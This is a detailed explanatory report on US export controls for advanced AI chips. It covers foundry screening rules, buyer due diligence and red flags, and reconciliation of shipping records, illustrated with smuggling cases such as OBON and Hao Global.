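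Authorised status requires much less. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of the countries in Country Groups A:1 and A:5, which are mostly US allies. It must not be located in a restricted country or have an ultimate parent there, and it must give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. BIS meant this to be temporary, and its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the end date from April to 31 December 2026. After that, only companies that have applied for approval can be authorised, and only for 180 days from the date of their application. A designer that applies on 31 December would lose the status at the end of June 2027 unless BIS has approved it by then.

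For other designers, the foundry needs a count showing that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors across all its advanced logic dies. A statement from the customer is not enough. The foundry can attest to the count if it does the packaging itself outside the restricted countries. Otherwise the attestation must come from one of the 24 packagers on a second BIS list, which includes Amkor, ASE and Samsung.

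The limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The rule gives no figure for 2028, though BIS presumably meant the 2027 limit to continue.

The transistor count is a rough guide to computing power. BIS considers it very unlikely that a chip below the limit is an advanced AI chip, but the H100 gives some reason for doubt. It has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,832, roughly 198 per billion transistors. At that ratio, a chip with 25 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 4,950, above the 4,800 threshold. Such a chip would remain controlled, since a low count removes only the presumption, but the foundry would have no automatic warning.

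Even if a chip does belong in the most restricted category, as Nvidia's data centre chips do, the foundry can send it to a packager without a licence under an exception for manufacturing, provided the chip's designer is approved or authorised.

### The quarterly reports

Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on the chips they make for authorised designers that are, or are presumed to be, in the restricted category. The report lists the designer, the products and the quantity sold. It also includes a know-your-customer (KYC) form with 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company lacks a website, whether its website's network address is in a different region from its office, and whether it is ordering more than a firm of its size would need. Others cover parent companies in restricted countries, senior engineers who also work for a listed organisation, and payments from third countries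 with no other part in the deal. Any "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag.

The form works well for identifying companies that exist mainly on paper. But a working design company with an office, a website and engineers would answer "no" to most of the questions even if it were ordering for someone else. The reported quantities may be more useful against such a company, because BIS can compare them with the products the company sells.

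Approved designers are exempt from these reports. The reports also don't cover designers whose chips pass on transistor count alone, although BIS knows least about that group.

### A design taken through the test

Suppose a start-up in Penang, Malaysia, designs a chip that analyses video from security cameras. It orders the chip from TSMC on a 7-nanometre process that fits about 90 million transistors per square millimetre. The die measures 300 square millimetres, and each package contains one die and no high-bandwidth memory.

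Because 7 nanometres is more advanced than 16/14, TSMC must presume that this is a data centre chip. The start-up is not on the approved list, and it cannot be authorised because Malaysia is in neither of the eligible country groups. Its datasheet therefore can't overturn the presumption, even if the TPP figure is accurate.

TSMC then estimates the number of transistors:

90 million × 300 = 27 billion

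The chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, so under the January 2025 rule, TSMC would have rebutted the presumption by packaging it in Taiwan and attesting to the transistor count.

Small changes to the order would have changed the result:

- With two dies in each package, the count would be 54 billion and the presumption would stand.
- A die of 360 square millimetres would give an estimate of 32.4 billion, which is too many for 2026 but acceptable in 2027, since the package has no high-bandwidth memory.
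- TSMC could also have counted that larger die's transistors from the layout file. The quick estimate assumes that the die is packed as tightly as the process allows, so the true figure may be much lower.
- If TSMC had sent bare wafers to a packager that was not on the BIS list, nobody could have given a valid attestation, however small the die.

Sophgo's alleged orders would probably have failed at this last point. The committee's letter describes the problem as foundries exporting unpackaged dies to designers they had not properly checked. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could be neither approved nor authorised.

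### What the November 2026 rule narrowed

The presumption determines how a chip is classified, but whether the foundry needs a licence also depends on where the chip is going. The worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, so it was unclear whether a foundry still needed a licence to ship a presumed AI chip to a designer in, say, Singapore. The House Select Committee on China said that, as far as it knew, TSMC and others had kept following the foundry rule, but it feared that a foundry could use the uncertainty as an excuse not to comply. It asked BIS to issue guidance or create a separate worldwide requirement.

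The National Law Review reports that BIS chose the separate requirement in its November 2026 rule, and that it applies whenever a chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers are among those who cannot be authorised, so those without approved status face immediate disruption.

The rule also ended the use of transistor counts for many designers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a foundry can no longer rely on a count if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The restriction covers a company registered in Germany with a parent in Beijing, for example, and a design firm in Singapore.

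The start-up in Penang now needs approved status, or TSMC needs a licence. The chip's count of 27 billion transistors no longer affects this. The same would apply to a much smaller chip. A 50-square-millimetre die on the same process has at most 4.5 billion transistors, far too few for a leading data centre processor, but TSMC would still have to treat it as one.

*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in a Korean trade newspaper, describes the change as a way to stop Chinese investors from setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia and splitting an AI chip into parts that each fall below the limit. It says small and medium-sized designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor counts. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, and the newspaper expects the change to hurt them and Samsung's foundry. A shell company in a country outside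 the named groups can still use the transistor count, so the change may move the problem to those countries.

### Why the burden of proof falls on the designer

Most exporters may ship unless they know of or suspect diversion. That test works badly for foundries because they know a lot about the chip but very little about its eventual buyer, so a customer with a plausible story gives them no reason to refuse. Under the presumption, a foundry needs a licence unless it has acceptable evidence, so it can no longer rely on ignorance.

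The evidence also comes from whoever can provide it most reliably. The foundry can check the node, and the packager can count the dies. The designer knows its own owners and products, so an honest designer should be able to document them more cheaply than a foundry could investigate them. BIS adds that very few foundries can make chips this advanced, so a few companies can check many more designers.

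The screening mainly burdens small, honest designers in countries that face stricter screening. BIS extended the April 2026 deadline partly because it needed more time to process applications, and it estimated that the extension would lead to only about 20 more approved designers. If the review remains slow, a legitimate Malaysian company could miss a product cycle while it waits for approval.

The foundry accepts performance figures from authorised designers, although the government has not vetted these companies as it vets approved designers. A front company in an allied country could therefore pass the foundry's screening if it hid its real owner. The end of open-ended authorised status on 31 December should reduce that risk.

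The same approach would be hard to apply to finished servers. A chip's node and transistor count help determine whether it needs controlling, but an H100 server is the same machine whether the buyer is a bank in Bangkok or a smuggler. A presumption against the buyer would require a licence for nearly every sale, which is close to what the AI Diffusion Rule attempted. The foundry rule also doesn't cover what happens after an approved designer sells its chips. TSMC can be certain that an H100 is Nvidia's own design without knowing who will buy it.

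## Screening a buyer before the sale

Unlike a foundry, a company that sells finished servers may ship without a licence unless the destination, the buyer or the intended use requires one. The seller itself usually has to find out whether a licence is required, and how much it must investigate depends on what the law counts as knowledge.

### When an exporter "knows"

BIS defines knowledge of a fact as certainty or "an awareness of a high probability" that the fact exists or will come about. BIS can infer this awareness if the exporter consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided learning them. A sales director who thinks an order from Bangkok is very probably bound for Shenzhen, and ships it without asking, can therefore "know" of a diversion that nobody ever confirmed. The definition gives no percentage. In ThinkSet's *AI Infrastructure* (2025), the export lawyer Mike Huneke reduces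 it to a question for company leaders: "What do we think is really happening here?"

The test concerns what the exporter was aware of, so a merely careless company may not meet it. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard and dropping the words "high probability", but the current definition contains neither change. BIS has recently made more use of the existing wording. A 2025 settlement was based on an exporter's awareness of a high probability and not only on what it actually knew, according to a legal commentary published by NYU (2025).

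BIS's standing guidance for exporters, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, turns the definition into steps. An exporter that sees no red flag may generally rely on what the customer says without verifying it. If there is a red flag, the exporter must ask about the end use, end user or destination. If the answers explain the flag, it may ship. If they do not, it should either drop the sale or send BIS all the information it has, normally in a licence application, and wait. Ignoring the flag and shipping gives BIS evidence that the exporter had reason to know of a violation, according to Mayer Brown's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

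A company may not self-blind by telling its salespeople to discourage customers from discussing the end use. BIS usually treats such a policy as a reason for a heavier penalty. It can also attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole company, so salespeople need a way to report suspicions to someone senior. The guidance does not cover an employee who hides what he knows from his employer, which is what Super Micro says happened in its case.

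### Identifying the buyer

Screening begins with identifying the buyer. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists what an exporter should collect: the customer's name, address, website and line of business, the delivery and installation addresses, and the headquarters of the customer, the end user and their ultimate parents. A new customer should also supply its business licence. The customer states whether it will use the chips, keep them in stock, resell them to a named buyer or rent them out, and signs a certificate.

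Most exporters already collect some information about the buyer. Avellar and Grunewald say a routine check covers the company's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements, and sometimes includes a look at the local company register. For high-risk sales, they would add the registration number, the directors, the main shareholders and their percentage stakes, and the addresses of the data centres. The source of the evidence matters as much as the amount, because a register extract that the exporter downloads itself is better evidence than a copy supplied by the buyer.

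The signed certificate is weak evidence because the buyer is vouching for itself. Huneke notes that people planning a diversion will sign any number of certificates. The certificate still tells an honest buyer what the rules forbid, and a refusal to sign may be a red flag. If the buyer lied, its signature can help prosecutors show intent.

BIS also recommends checking whether the company was founded after October 2022, when the chip controls began. ALX Solutions, a California company, was founded 20 days after the licence requirement was introduced for the chips it allegedly sent to China, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. In another case, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a Florida company, ordered AI chips and used fake contracts naming end users in Malaysia and Thailand.

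Both companies were American, so sales to them were domestic, with no foreign address on the order. Several of the May 2025 red flags therefore apply to domestic customers too. One is a customer that gives a home address as the only site for more chips than an individual could use. Another is a company with almost no online presence, or one whose English website differs suspiciously from its website in another language. An exporter that reads only the English site can miss a Chinese parent company named on the other site.

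### Matching names against the lists

Once it knows the parties, the exporter compares their names with the government's lists. Avellar and Grunewald name five sources:

- the Entity List;
- the Military End-User List;
- the Denied Persons List, of people and firms whose export privileges BIS has revoked;
- the Unverified List, of firms whose good faith BIS could not confirm;
- the Treasury Department's sanctions lists.

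Shipping to a company on the Entity List without the required licence is a violation even if the exporter does so unknowingly, and the exporter's knowledge affects only the penalty, according to Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates*. The Entity List and Military End-User List together name more than 3,000 organisations.

Software can run the comparison in seconds, but names are hard to match because a Chinese company's legal name is in Chinese characters and it may use several English versions. If the exporter accepts only close matches, the software will miss some of these versions, but looser matching means checking many unrelated companies with similar names. A more thorough check uses the original script, the registration number, former names and addresses, and covers the consignee, the freight forwarder and the data centre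 as well as the buyer. BIS red flags include an address shared with a listed company and a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a listed company.

Even perfect name matching can find only companies that the government has already listed. Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, but the Commerce Department did not blacklist it until November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data center linked to Alice Huang*. Before then, searches for its name could have returned no match. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

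### Tracing ownership to the ultimate parent

To find out whether a buyer is a restricted-country company, the exporter has to trace the buyer's ownership up to a company that no other company controls. Suppose a buyer in Kuala Lumpur belongs to a holding company in Singapore, which belongs to a company in an offshore financial centre. The Malaysian and Singaporean registers may be easy to search, but many offshore registers do not publish shareholders. If the exporter cannot find out who owns the offshore company, that is a red flag under the May 2025 guidance, and the exporter may not assume that the ultimate parent is harmless.

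Ownership may soon matter for the Entity List as well. Traditionally, the restrictions on a listed company have not applied to a separate subsidiary unless BIS listed it too. BIS's Affiliates Rule, which took effect in September 2025, extended the restrictions to foreign companies that are at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* reports that the rule is due to take effect again on 10 January 2027 but could be suspended again.

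The rule adds up the stakes of different listed owners, so 30 percent and 20 percent together are enough. It also counts indirect ownership. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of the buyer, the rule covers the buyer, although the listed company's indirect share is only a quarter. Control alone does not trigger the rule. If a listed company appoints most of the buyer's board but owns 40 percent of its shares, that stake falls below the threshold, though exporters should still look more closely at such a buyer.

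The suspension makes less difference for advanced chips than for ordinary goods. A majority-owned subsidiary of a listed Chinese company will normally have a Chinese ultimate parent, so the exporter needs a licence to sell it advanced chips anyway. Cases where the listed company holds only a minority stake are harder.

Aivres, a server builder in Silicon Valley, is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States added to its Entity List in 2023. Nvidia could still legally sell chips to Aivres. Aivres then sold 32 racks holding about 2,300 Nvidia chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million, and the Shanghai start-up INF Tech arranged to use them. These details come from a Wall Street Journal report summarised in ServerNews' *Китайская INF Tech обошла санкции США на доступ к ИИ-чипам NVIDIA Blackwell*. INF Tech says it does no military research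 and complies with American law. The Affiliates Rule would not have covered Aivres even if it had been in force, because Inspur's stake is under 50 percent and the rule excludes American companies.

Exporters can buy software that maps ownership from corporate filings, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that its quality depends on the underlying data. Filings may be out of date, and a listed shareholder may be holding the shares for someone else. Owners can also change after the check. The National Law Review recommends contracts that require the buyer to report a change of control and allow the seller to hold or cancel shipments.

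When the Affiliates Rule is in force, an exporter that knows a listed company has a stake in its customer must work out the percentage. If it can't, and no licence exception applies, it has to apply for a licence. According to Mondaq, the application must describe the steps the exporter took and why they failed.

### Comparing the order with the buyer

The exporter then asks whether the buyer has any use for what it ordered. BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. If the allegations are true, Janford Realtor was a similar case.

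A cloud company is much harder to judge, since its business can justify almost any number of chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate checking a buyer's declared use against its line of business as low-effectiveness, because a determined smuggler can set up or buy a company in the right industry. Buying an old company would also get around the check on incorporation dates.

Buildings and electricity are harder to fake, because landlords and utilities have their own records of a data centre's floor space, cooling and grid connection. BIS tells exporters to get a written statement from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. It also recommends a visit or an independent audit to confirm the statement. BIS believes data centres able to run 10 megawatts or more of advanced servers deserve extra scrutiny, because they could provide a large amount of computing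 power for training Chinese AI models. A careful exporter would ask for the lease, the utility's confirmation of the power available, and the date when the site will be ready.

### Could OBON have powered its servers?

The OBON case is a rough test of this check. Prosecutors called the buyer only "Company-1". Bloomberg identified it as OBON, and Reuters could not reach the company for comment, according to MGR Online's *งานเข้า! สหรัฐฯ สงสัยว่าชิป Nvidia ถูกลักลอบส่งขาย 'จีน' ผ่านบริษัทใน 'ไทย'*. Converge Digest reports that the $2.5 billion is the value of server purchases in 2024 and 2025, and Fortune (2026) says the servers contained H200 and B200 chips.

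OBON's prices are not public, but another buyer's are. The Japanese cloud company Datasection agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 B200 chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised in ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*. That is $54,400 per chip, or about $435,000 for a server with eight. Nvidia's specifications give a maximum of about 14.3 kilowatts for its own eight-chip B200 server. If cooling and electrical losses add 30 percent, an assumption that suits a fairly efficient data centre in a hot country, the calculation is:

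$2.5 billion ÷ $435,000 ≈ 5,750 servers

5,750 × 14.3 kilowatts ≈ 82 megawatts

82 megawatts × 1.3 ≈ 107 megawatts

This estimate is close to the roughly 100 megawatts that officials said OBON lacked. It falls to about 86 megawatts at the $540,000 per server paid in the Taiwanese case. The share of H200 servers is unknown, but they would raise the estimate if they cost less than about $310,000 each, because an H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. Servers seldom all run at full power, which would lower it. The power requirement remains large under any of these changes.

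If Thailand has 300 megawatts of working AI data centres, within the range that Engadget reports, OBON would have needed more than a third of that. It would have needed a much smaller share of Thailand's total data centre capacity, but a hall designed for ordinary office servers may be unable to power and cool racks of AI servers. A better comparison is Datasection's publicly announced plan to install 587 servers with 4,696 B200 chips near Bangkok, according to Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre*. OBON's purchases would have filled almost ten such projects.

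An exporter would notice this only by adding up the orders. A single $50 million order is about 115 servers, which need less than 2 megawatts before cooling and would look unremarkable. Prosecutors say about $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. That is roughly 1,170 machines and 17 megawatts, well above BIS's threshold for extra scrutiny. BIS published the threshold on 13 May, too late to guide most of those shipments, but it had long warned in general terms about orders that do not fit the buyer.

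Under BIS's guidance, the red flag would be the data centre's failure to confirm that it can run the servers, so Nvidia's reply that a start-up's growth plan is not a red flag does not settle the matter. A growth plan might explain that failure, but the exporter would have to find out whether the explanation is true. For a company about to need 80 megawatts or more, evidence such as a lease, a construction contract or an agreement with the power company should not be hard to find. Nvidia's statement did not mention any.

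Nvidia has some better arguments. Super Micro sold the servers and had the full order history. Shipments to a Thai company with no Chinese parent did not need a licence at the time, and BIS says its standing guidance neither changes nor interprets the regulations. Prosecutors allege false documents and inspections staged with replica servers, so a statement about OBON's data centre might have been false too, though a letter obtained directly from the power company would have been harder to fake.

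### Resolving red flags

BIS's May 2025 guidance lists 11 red flags for advanced chips. Most can have an innocent explanation, which the exporter has to check before it ships. The table covers the flags about the buyer, its owners and its site, and the last column suggests evidence that could resolve each one.

| Red flag | Possible innocent explanation | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
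| First advanced chips bought after October 2022, or a sharp increase since | The AI boom began at about the same time | Investors, staff and customers that match the growth |
| Home address, virtual office or law firm given as the buyer's location | A young company with no office of its own | Lease for the site where the chips will run |
| Installation address unknown | The buyer is still choosing a data centre | Signed contract with a data centre, before shipment |
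| Headquarters of the ultimate parent unknown | Private investors want confidentiality | Ownership documents for each company in the chain |
| Freight forwarder, mail centre or unrelated shop named as final recipient | An agent is receiving the goods | Name and address of the actual user |
| Address shared with a listed company, or similar to it | Both rent space in the same tower | Separate leases, owners and directors |
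| Data centre can't confirm power, cooling or space | The site is under construction | Utility's confirmation and completion date |

The flags differ greatly in how much they reveal about smuggling. One applies to customers that received no advanced chips before October 2022, and another to customers that did and have since bought significantly more. Together they cover every customer except those that already had such chips and whose purchases have not grown much. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the controls began, so most honest cloud companies will have raised at least one of these flags. On their own, these two flags are weak evidence of smuggling, but they are a reason to look at the rest of the file. A data centre that cannot confirm its power supply raises a rarer and much more informative flag.

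BIS also treats it as a red flag if the purchaser's address is in a country to which exporting the chips requires a licence. The exporter resolves this red flag by getting the licence. Another arises if a cloud company cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. Confirming this requires checking the cloud company's own customers.

BIS does not assign points to the flags or say how many make a high probability, so exporters have to judge them in combination. A two-year-old company without a website may just be small. If it also refuses to name its parent and has nowhere to put the servers, an innocent explanation is less likely, because it would have to account for all of these facts.

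In a routine check, a salesperson emails the customer about the flag and files the reply, so the explanation comes from the person whose honesty is in doubt. In a thorough check, the seller asks for confirmation from someone with separate records and a reason to be truthful, such as the landlord or the buyer's auditor. Someone who does not earn commission on the sale should then decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

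### Deciding and keeping the record

An exporter that has resolved every flag can ship if the sale needs no licence. Fewer sales qualify now that the November 2026 rule covers Thailand and four other countries. Under the rule, chips for those countries need no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports, according to the National Law Review. The exporter would now have to apply to BIS for a licence before shipping an order like OBON's. The exporter's screening would still supply much of the information in the application.

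Under the November 2026 rule, exporters must also warn the buyer that renting large amounts of computing power to restricted-country companies after the sale will require BIS's authorisation. BIS had already advised exporters in May 2025 to tell customers in advance that the chips would remain subject to US export rules.

The exporter should screen the parties again just before shipment, since months can pass after the order and BIS may have listed one of them in the meantime. It then has to keep its records, in most cases for five years. A useful file contains the register extracts, the list searches with their dates, the ownership chart, each red flag with the evidence that resolved it, and the name of the person who approved the sale. A note saying only that the customer "passed KYC" doesn't show what the exporter checked or found. Investigators can use a full file to work out what the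 company knew on the day it shipped, and it may be the best defence for an honest exporter that a buyer deceived.

Nobody outside the company routinely reads these files. Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters submit a standard form for each high-risk customer, confirming that they have searched the lists, verified the owners and resolved any red flags. BIS's software would compare the forms with shipping records to find customers for whom the exporter had filed nothing. This would expose missing checks, but human reviewers would still have to identify checks that were done poorly.

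### Fronts that pass and honest firms that fail

Screening can mistakenly approve a front company with a credible business or reject an honest company that looks like a front. Stricter standards reduce the first error but increase the second.

Suppose 1,000 new cloud companies want to buy chips and 20 of them are fronts. A red flag picks out 18 of the fronts but also 60 percent of the honest companies, so the exporter has 606 flagged buyers, of which 588 are honest. If it refuses them all, it turns away more than half of the legitimate buyers and still sells to two fronts. To separate the flagged fronts from the honest companies, it has to investigate each flagged buyer, which takes staff.

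Crude fronts are fairly easy to spot. ALX Solutions allegedly listed freight forwarders as the final recipients of its chips and sold to companies with no apparent infrastructure to use them. It also failed a BIS inspection in Singapore. A better front has a plausible business, an office, staff who can answer technical questions, and perhaps some genuine customers. OBON, which Bloomberg linked to Thailand's national AI programme, was a much more convincing buyer than a Florida estate agency. With a buyer like this, evidence about the site, such as its power supply, may be the exporter's only reason for doubt.

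An honest buyer can look suspicious, as Datasection did. It moved from marketing services into AI data centres and within months was buying thousands of advanced chips. An exporter would expect such a change of business and sudden growth from a front company. Yet the equipment reportedly arrived in Osaka, where Datasection had said it would go, and the company says that Nvidia and the US Commerce Department approved its use of the chips. The Financial Times reported that the main user was Tencent, a Chinese technology group, but Datasection would not confirm this. Renting to Tencent was widely considered legal at the time. An exporter worried about smuggling could have wrongly refused the sale. A more patient check would have found the servers in place but might still have missed who was using them.

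Commercial incentives make both errors worse. An exporter that refuses a start-up's order for four servers loses less than $2 million and avoids the cost of an investigation. Refusing OBON would have cost Super Micro $2.5 billion. Small new companies are therefore the easiest to turn away, even though the largest orders can do the most damage if they are diverted.

Delivering in stages can reduce the risk that a seller turns away an honest buyer or supplies a smuggler. The seller ships enough servers for the space that is ready, confirms they are running, and then sends more. An honest start-up gets its first machines without proving it can house all of them, and a smuggler gets only one batch before the next check. This takes the seller more time and depends on a reliable inspection.

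Nvidia's halt to server shipments after the November 2026 rule, also reported in Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments and Test Thailand’s Data Center* (2026), was a blunter measure, because even buyers with complete paperwork and a finished data centre had to wait.

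## Checking the documents against the movement of goods

Once an exporter approves a buyer and the servers ship, every company that handles them makes a record. By comparing these records, an investigator can sometimes show that a server never reached the approved address or left it soon afterwards. This works only if some of the records come from people who did not rely on the buyer's account, and most shipping papers are based on it.

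### The papers of one shipment

Suppose that in early 2026, when sales to an ordinary Malaysian company did not yet need a licence, a reseller in California sold 20 servers with eight H100 chips each to a data centre operator in Johor.

The operator writes the purchase order, which lists the model, quantity, price and delivery address. The reseller can call the operator to check that the order is genuine. Without that call, the order proves only that someone used the operator's name. In one criminal case, the Justice Department alleges that three people used the names of Thai companies to buy servers for China. In October 2023 one of them ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of which contained controlled chips.

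The end user signs a statement naming the company that will use the servers and the place where it will install them. The reseller can check this statement with the data centre. The signed statement also proves that the signer knew about the restrictions, which matters mostly if there is a court case.

The reseller writes the invoice, which gives the price and the parties, and the packing list, which gives the boxes and their weights. Customs officers in both countries use the invoice to value the goods. An honest seller's invoice is good evidence of what it sold and to whom, but a smuggler who exports through a shell company can write a false one.

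Before the servers leave, the reseller or its freight forwarder files Electronic Export Information with the US government. The filing gives the goods' description, value and classification, the parties, the destination, and either a licence number or the reason no licence is needed. It is required for goods worth $2,500 or more, and for goods of any value that need a licence, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) in the Texas smuggling case. Knowingly filing false information is a federal crime. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can see the filings, but the public cannot. Nvidia therefore can't look up what its customers' customers have exported. The filing covers only departures from the United States, so a server that later travels from Johor to Shenzhen needs no second filing.

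The carrier or forwarder issues an air waybill for air freight or a bill of lading for sea freight, using details from the shipper. Either document names the consignee (the party due to receive the goods) and gives the number of packages, the weight and a description. Carriers charge largely by weight, so they have a reason to get it right. They rarely open the boxes, and many bills of lading qualify the description with "said to contain". When a forwarder combines several customers' goods, the carrier's waybill may name only the forwarder and its agent abroad. The forwarder issues a separate waybill that names the real seller and buyer.

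In Malaysia, the operator or its customs broker files an import declaration, which Malaysian customs can compare with the boxes. The reseller sees it only if the operator sends a copy, and BIS normally has to ask the Malaysian government for a copy. The declaration proves that someone declared the goods, but not that the goods stayed in the country.

When the goods arrive, staff at a warehouse or the data centre's loading dock write a receipt with the date and the number of boxes, and sometimes the serial numbers. The receipt is fairly good evidence that the boxes arrived if the warehouse is independent of the buyer. It is weak evidence of what they contain if nobody opened them.

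### Documentary and transactional records

Most of these papers are made to complete a sale or a shipment, and they mostly describe what is supposed to happen, so they can be false from the start. They can also match perfectly, because the forwarder copies the description from the invoice and the customs broker copies it from the waybill. Five matching papers may therefore all rest on a single statement by the buyer.

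Transactional records are made in the ordinary course of business. A bank records a transfer because it has to debit an account, and a carrier scans a box to avoid losing it. The people who make these records usually have no stake in the account given in the export documents and may never have heard it. The records arrive later, often after the servers have left. If the account is false, the records tend to conflict with the export documents and with one another.

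| Record | Type | When | Author | Who has access | What a false entry would require |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Documentary | Before the sale | Buyer | Seller | A company name, real or borrowed |
| End-user statement | Documentary | Before the sale | End user | Seller, BIS if it asks | A signature |
| Invoice | Documentary | At the sale | Seller | Buyer, customs in both countries | A dishonest seller or a shell company |
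| US export filing | Documentary | Before departure | Exporter or forwarder | BIS, Census Bureau, US customs | False details on one form |
| Waybill: names and description | Documentary | At handover to the carrier | Carrier or forwarder, from the shipper's details | Shipper, consignee, customs | False instructions to the forwarder |
| Import declaration | Documentary | On arrival | Importer or its broker | Customs in that country | False details on one form |
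| Carrier's weights and tracking scans | Transactional | In transit | Carrier | Shipper, consignee | Boxes of the right weight that make the trip |
| Warehouse receipt | Transactional | On arrival | Warehouse | Warehouse and its client | A helper in the warehouse, or boxes with something else inside |
| Payment | Transactional | Around the sale | Banks on both sides | Payer, payee, banks | Moving real money through the front company |
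| Warranty entry | Transactional | When a part fails | Server builder | Server builder | A copied serial number |

Smugglers can falsify every record in the table, but the transactional ones are harder to fake. A false end-user statement takes a few minutes to write. To produce a false tracking history, smugglers have to send real boxes to the declared address, so they pay for the freight and delay the servers.

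Investigators still need the documents. A payment from a Malaysian company to a Californian one looks normal by itself, but it becomes suspicious when the end-user statement names a different buyer. Investigators can make this comparison because the buyer committed to a particular user and place in the statement.

### Matching the records

Reconciliation means checking that records of the same goods agree. Avellar and Grunewald suggest doing this for a random sample of chips, as certification schemes already do for sustainable commodities. The checker first compares the licence documents, export filing, invoice, purchase order and end-user statement with one another, then with the carrier's tracking data, the waybill and the warehouse's records. An exporter, an outside auditor or BIS could do this. BIS already has the legal authority, though Avellar and Grunewald say it is unclear how systematically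 BIS uses it. They think language models could do much of the reading.

Quantities are the easiest to compare, as long as everyone counts the same unit. The 20 servers for Johor contain 160 chips and might travel in 20 crates or on ten pallets. A receipt for 12 servers could mean the other eight are on a later flight, so the checker has to wait before drawing a conclusion.

Serial numbers allow a more exact match because they identify individual machines. The serial numbers on the builder's list for the order should match those on the packing list and in the data centre's receiving log. But many customs forms and waybills leave out serial numbers, and smugglers have attached copied numbers to other machines.

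Weight is a useful check on a false description. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 20 similar machines should weigh at least 2.6 tonnes before packing:

20 × 130 kilograms = 2,600 kilograms

If the air waybill gives 3.2 tonnes and the Johor warehouse records 900 kilograms, most of the shipment went somewhere else. A smuggler can defeat this check by replacing the diverted chips with replicas of about the same weight.

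The dates on the documents should match the order of events. An end-user statement signed after the servers left California suggests that someone added it later to complete the file. A Malaysian export declaration for the same servers, dated three days after the import declaration, is more serious, because a buyer would not install 20 servers in a data centre for only three days.

The consignee on the waybill should be the end user or a company with a clear reason to receive goods for it. Forwarders and customs brokers often do. In that case, the checker also needs a record of delivery from the forwarder or broker to the end user.

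Avellar and Grunewald rate these document checks as low in effectiveness. They expect the checks to catch only smugglers of low to moderate sophistication, and think they are most useful for confirming that American companies are not selling directly to prohibited customers. The rating seems fair, because the papers all come from the exporter's side. In the criminal cases, the useful evidence mostly came from comparing those papers with records made by someone else.

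### The Texas case: chips exported as adapters

In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth reached China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

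Hao Global would have passed a check on its age because Hsu founded it in 2014, but it was inactive until October 2024, when it began buying chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Hsu confirmed in writing that controlled products had to stay in the United States unless he had a licence. His shipping papers for the first purchase, worth $10.8 million, described the chips as "Computer Servers". The shipment went to Singapore on 25 November 2024 and then to Hong Kong.

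The payments did not match the paperwork. Prosecutors say that buyers in the wider scheme claimed to be acting for customers in the United States or in countries such as Taiwan and Thailand. However, Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China.

Investigators also looked into a Hong Kong logistics company that had paid Hao Global at least $1.5 million directly. Prosecutors charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, with separately conspiring with the logistics company's employees. A BIS agent's affidavit against Gong alleges that he hired workers in New Jersey to cover the Nvidia labels on chips with labels for "Sandkyan", apparently an invented brand. The pallets then went to a shipping company in New York, which filed the export papers. The charges are not findings of guilt.

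The affidavit contains enough detail for a worked reconciliation of the shipping company's filings between March and May 2025:

| Item | In the export filings | In other records |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | "Adapter group", "adapter module" or "adapter board" | Warehouse photographs of Nvidia baseboards, which are circuit boards that hold eight GPUs |
| Classification | Left blank, "no license required" | H100 and H200 products fall under 4A090 and need a licence for China and Hong Kong |
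| Destination | An air freight facility near Toronto's airport | A March bill of lading for "adapter groups" with the Hong Kong logistics company as final consignee |
| Exporter | A company with an address in Colorado | A shared office where nobody knew the company, and no valid bank account |
| Exporter's contact | An agent of the Colorado company | An employee of a technology company in Shenzhen, named in the shipping papers |

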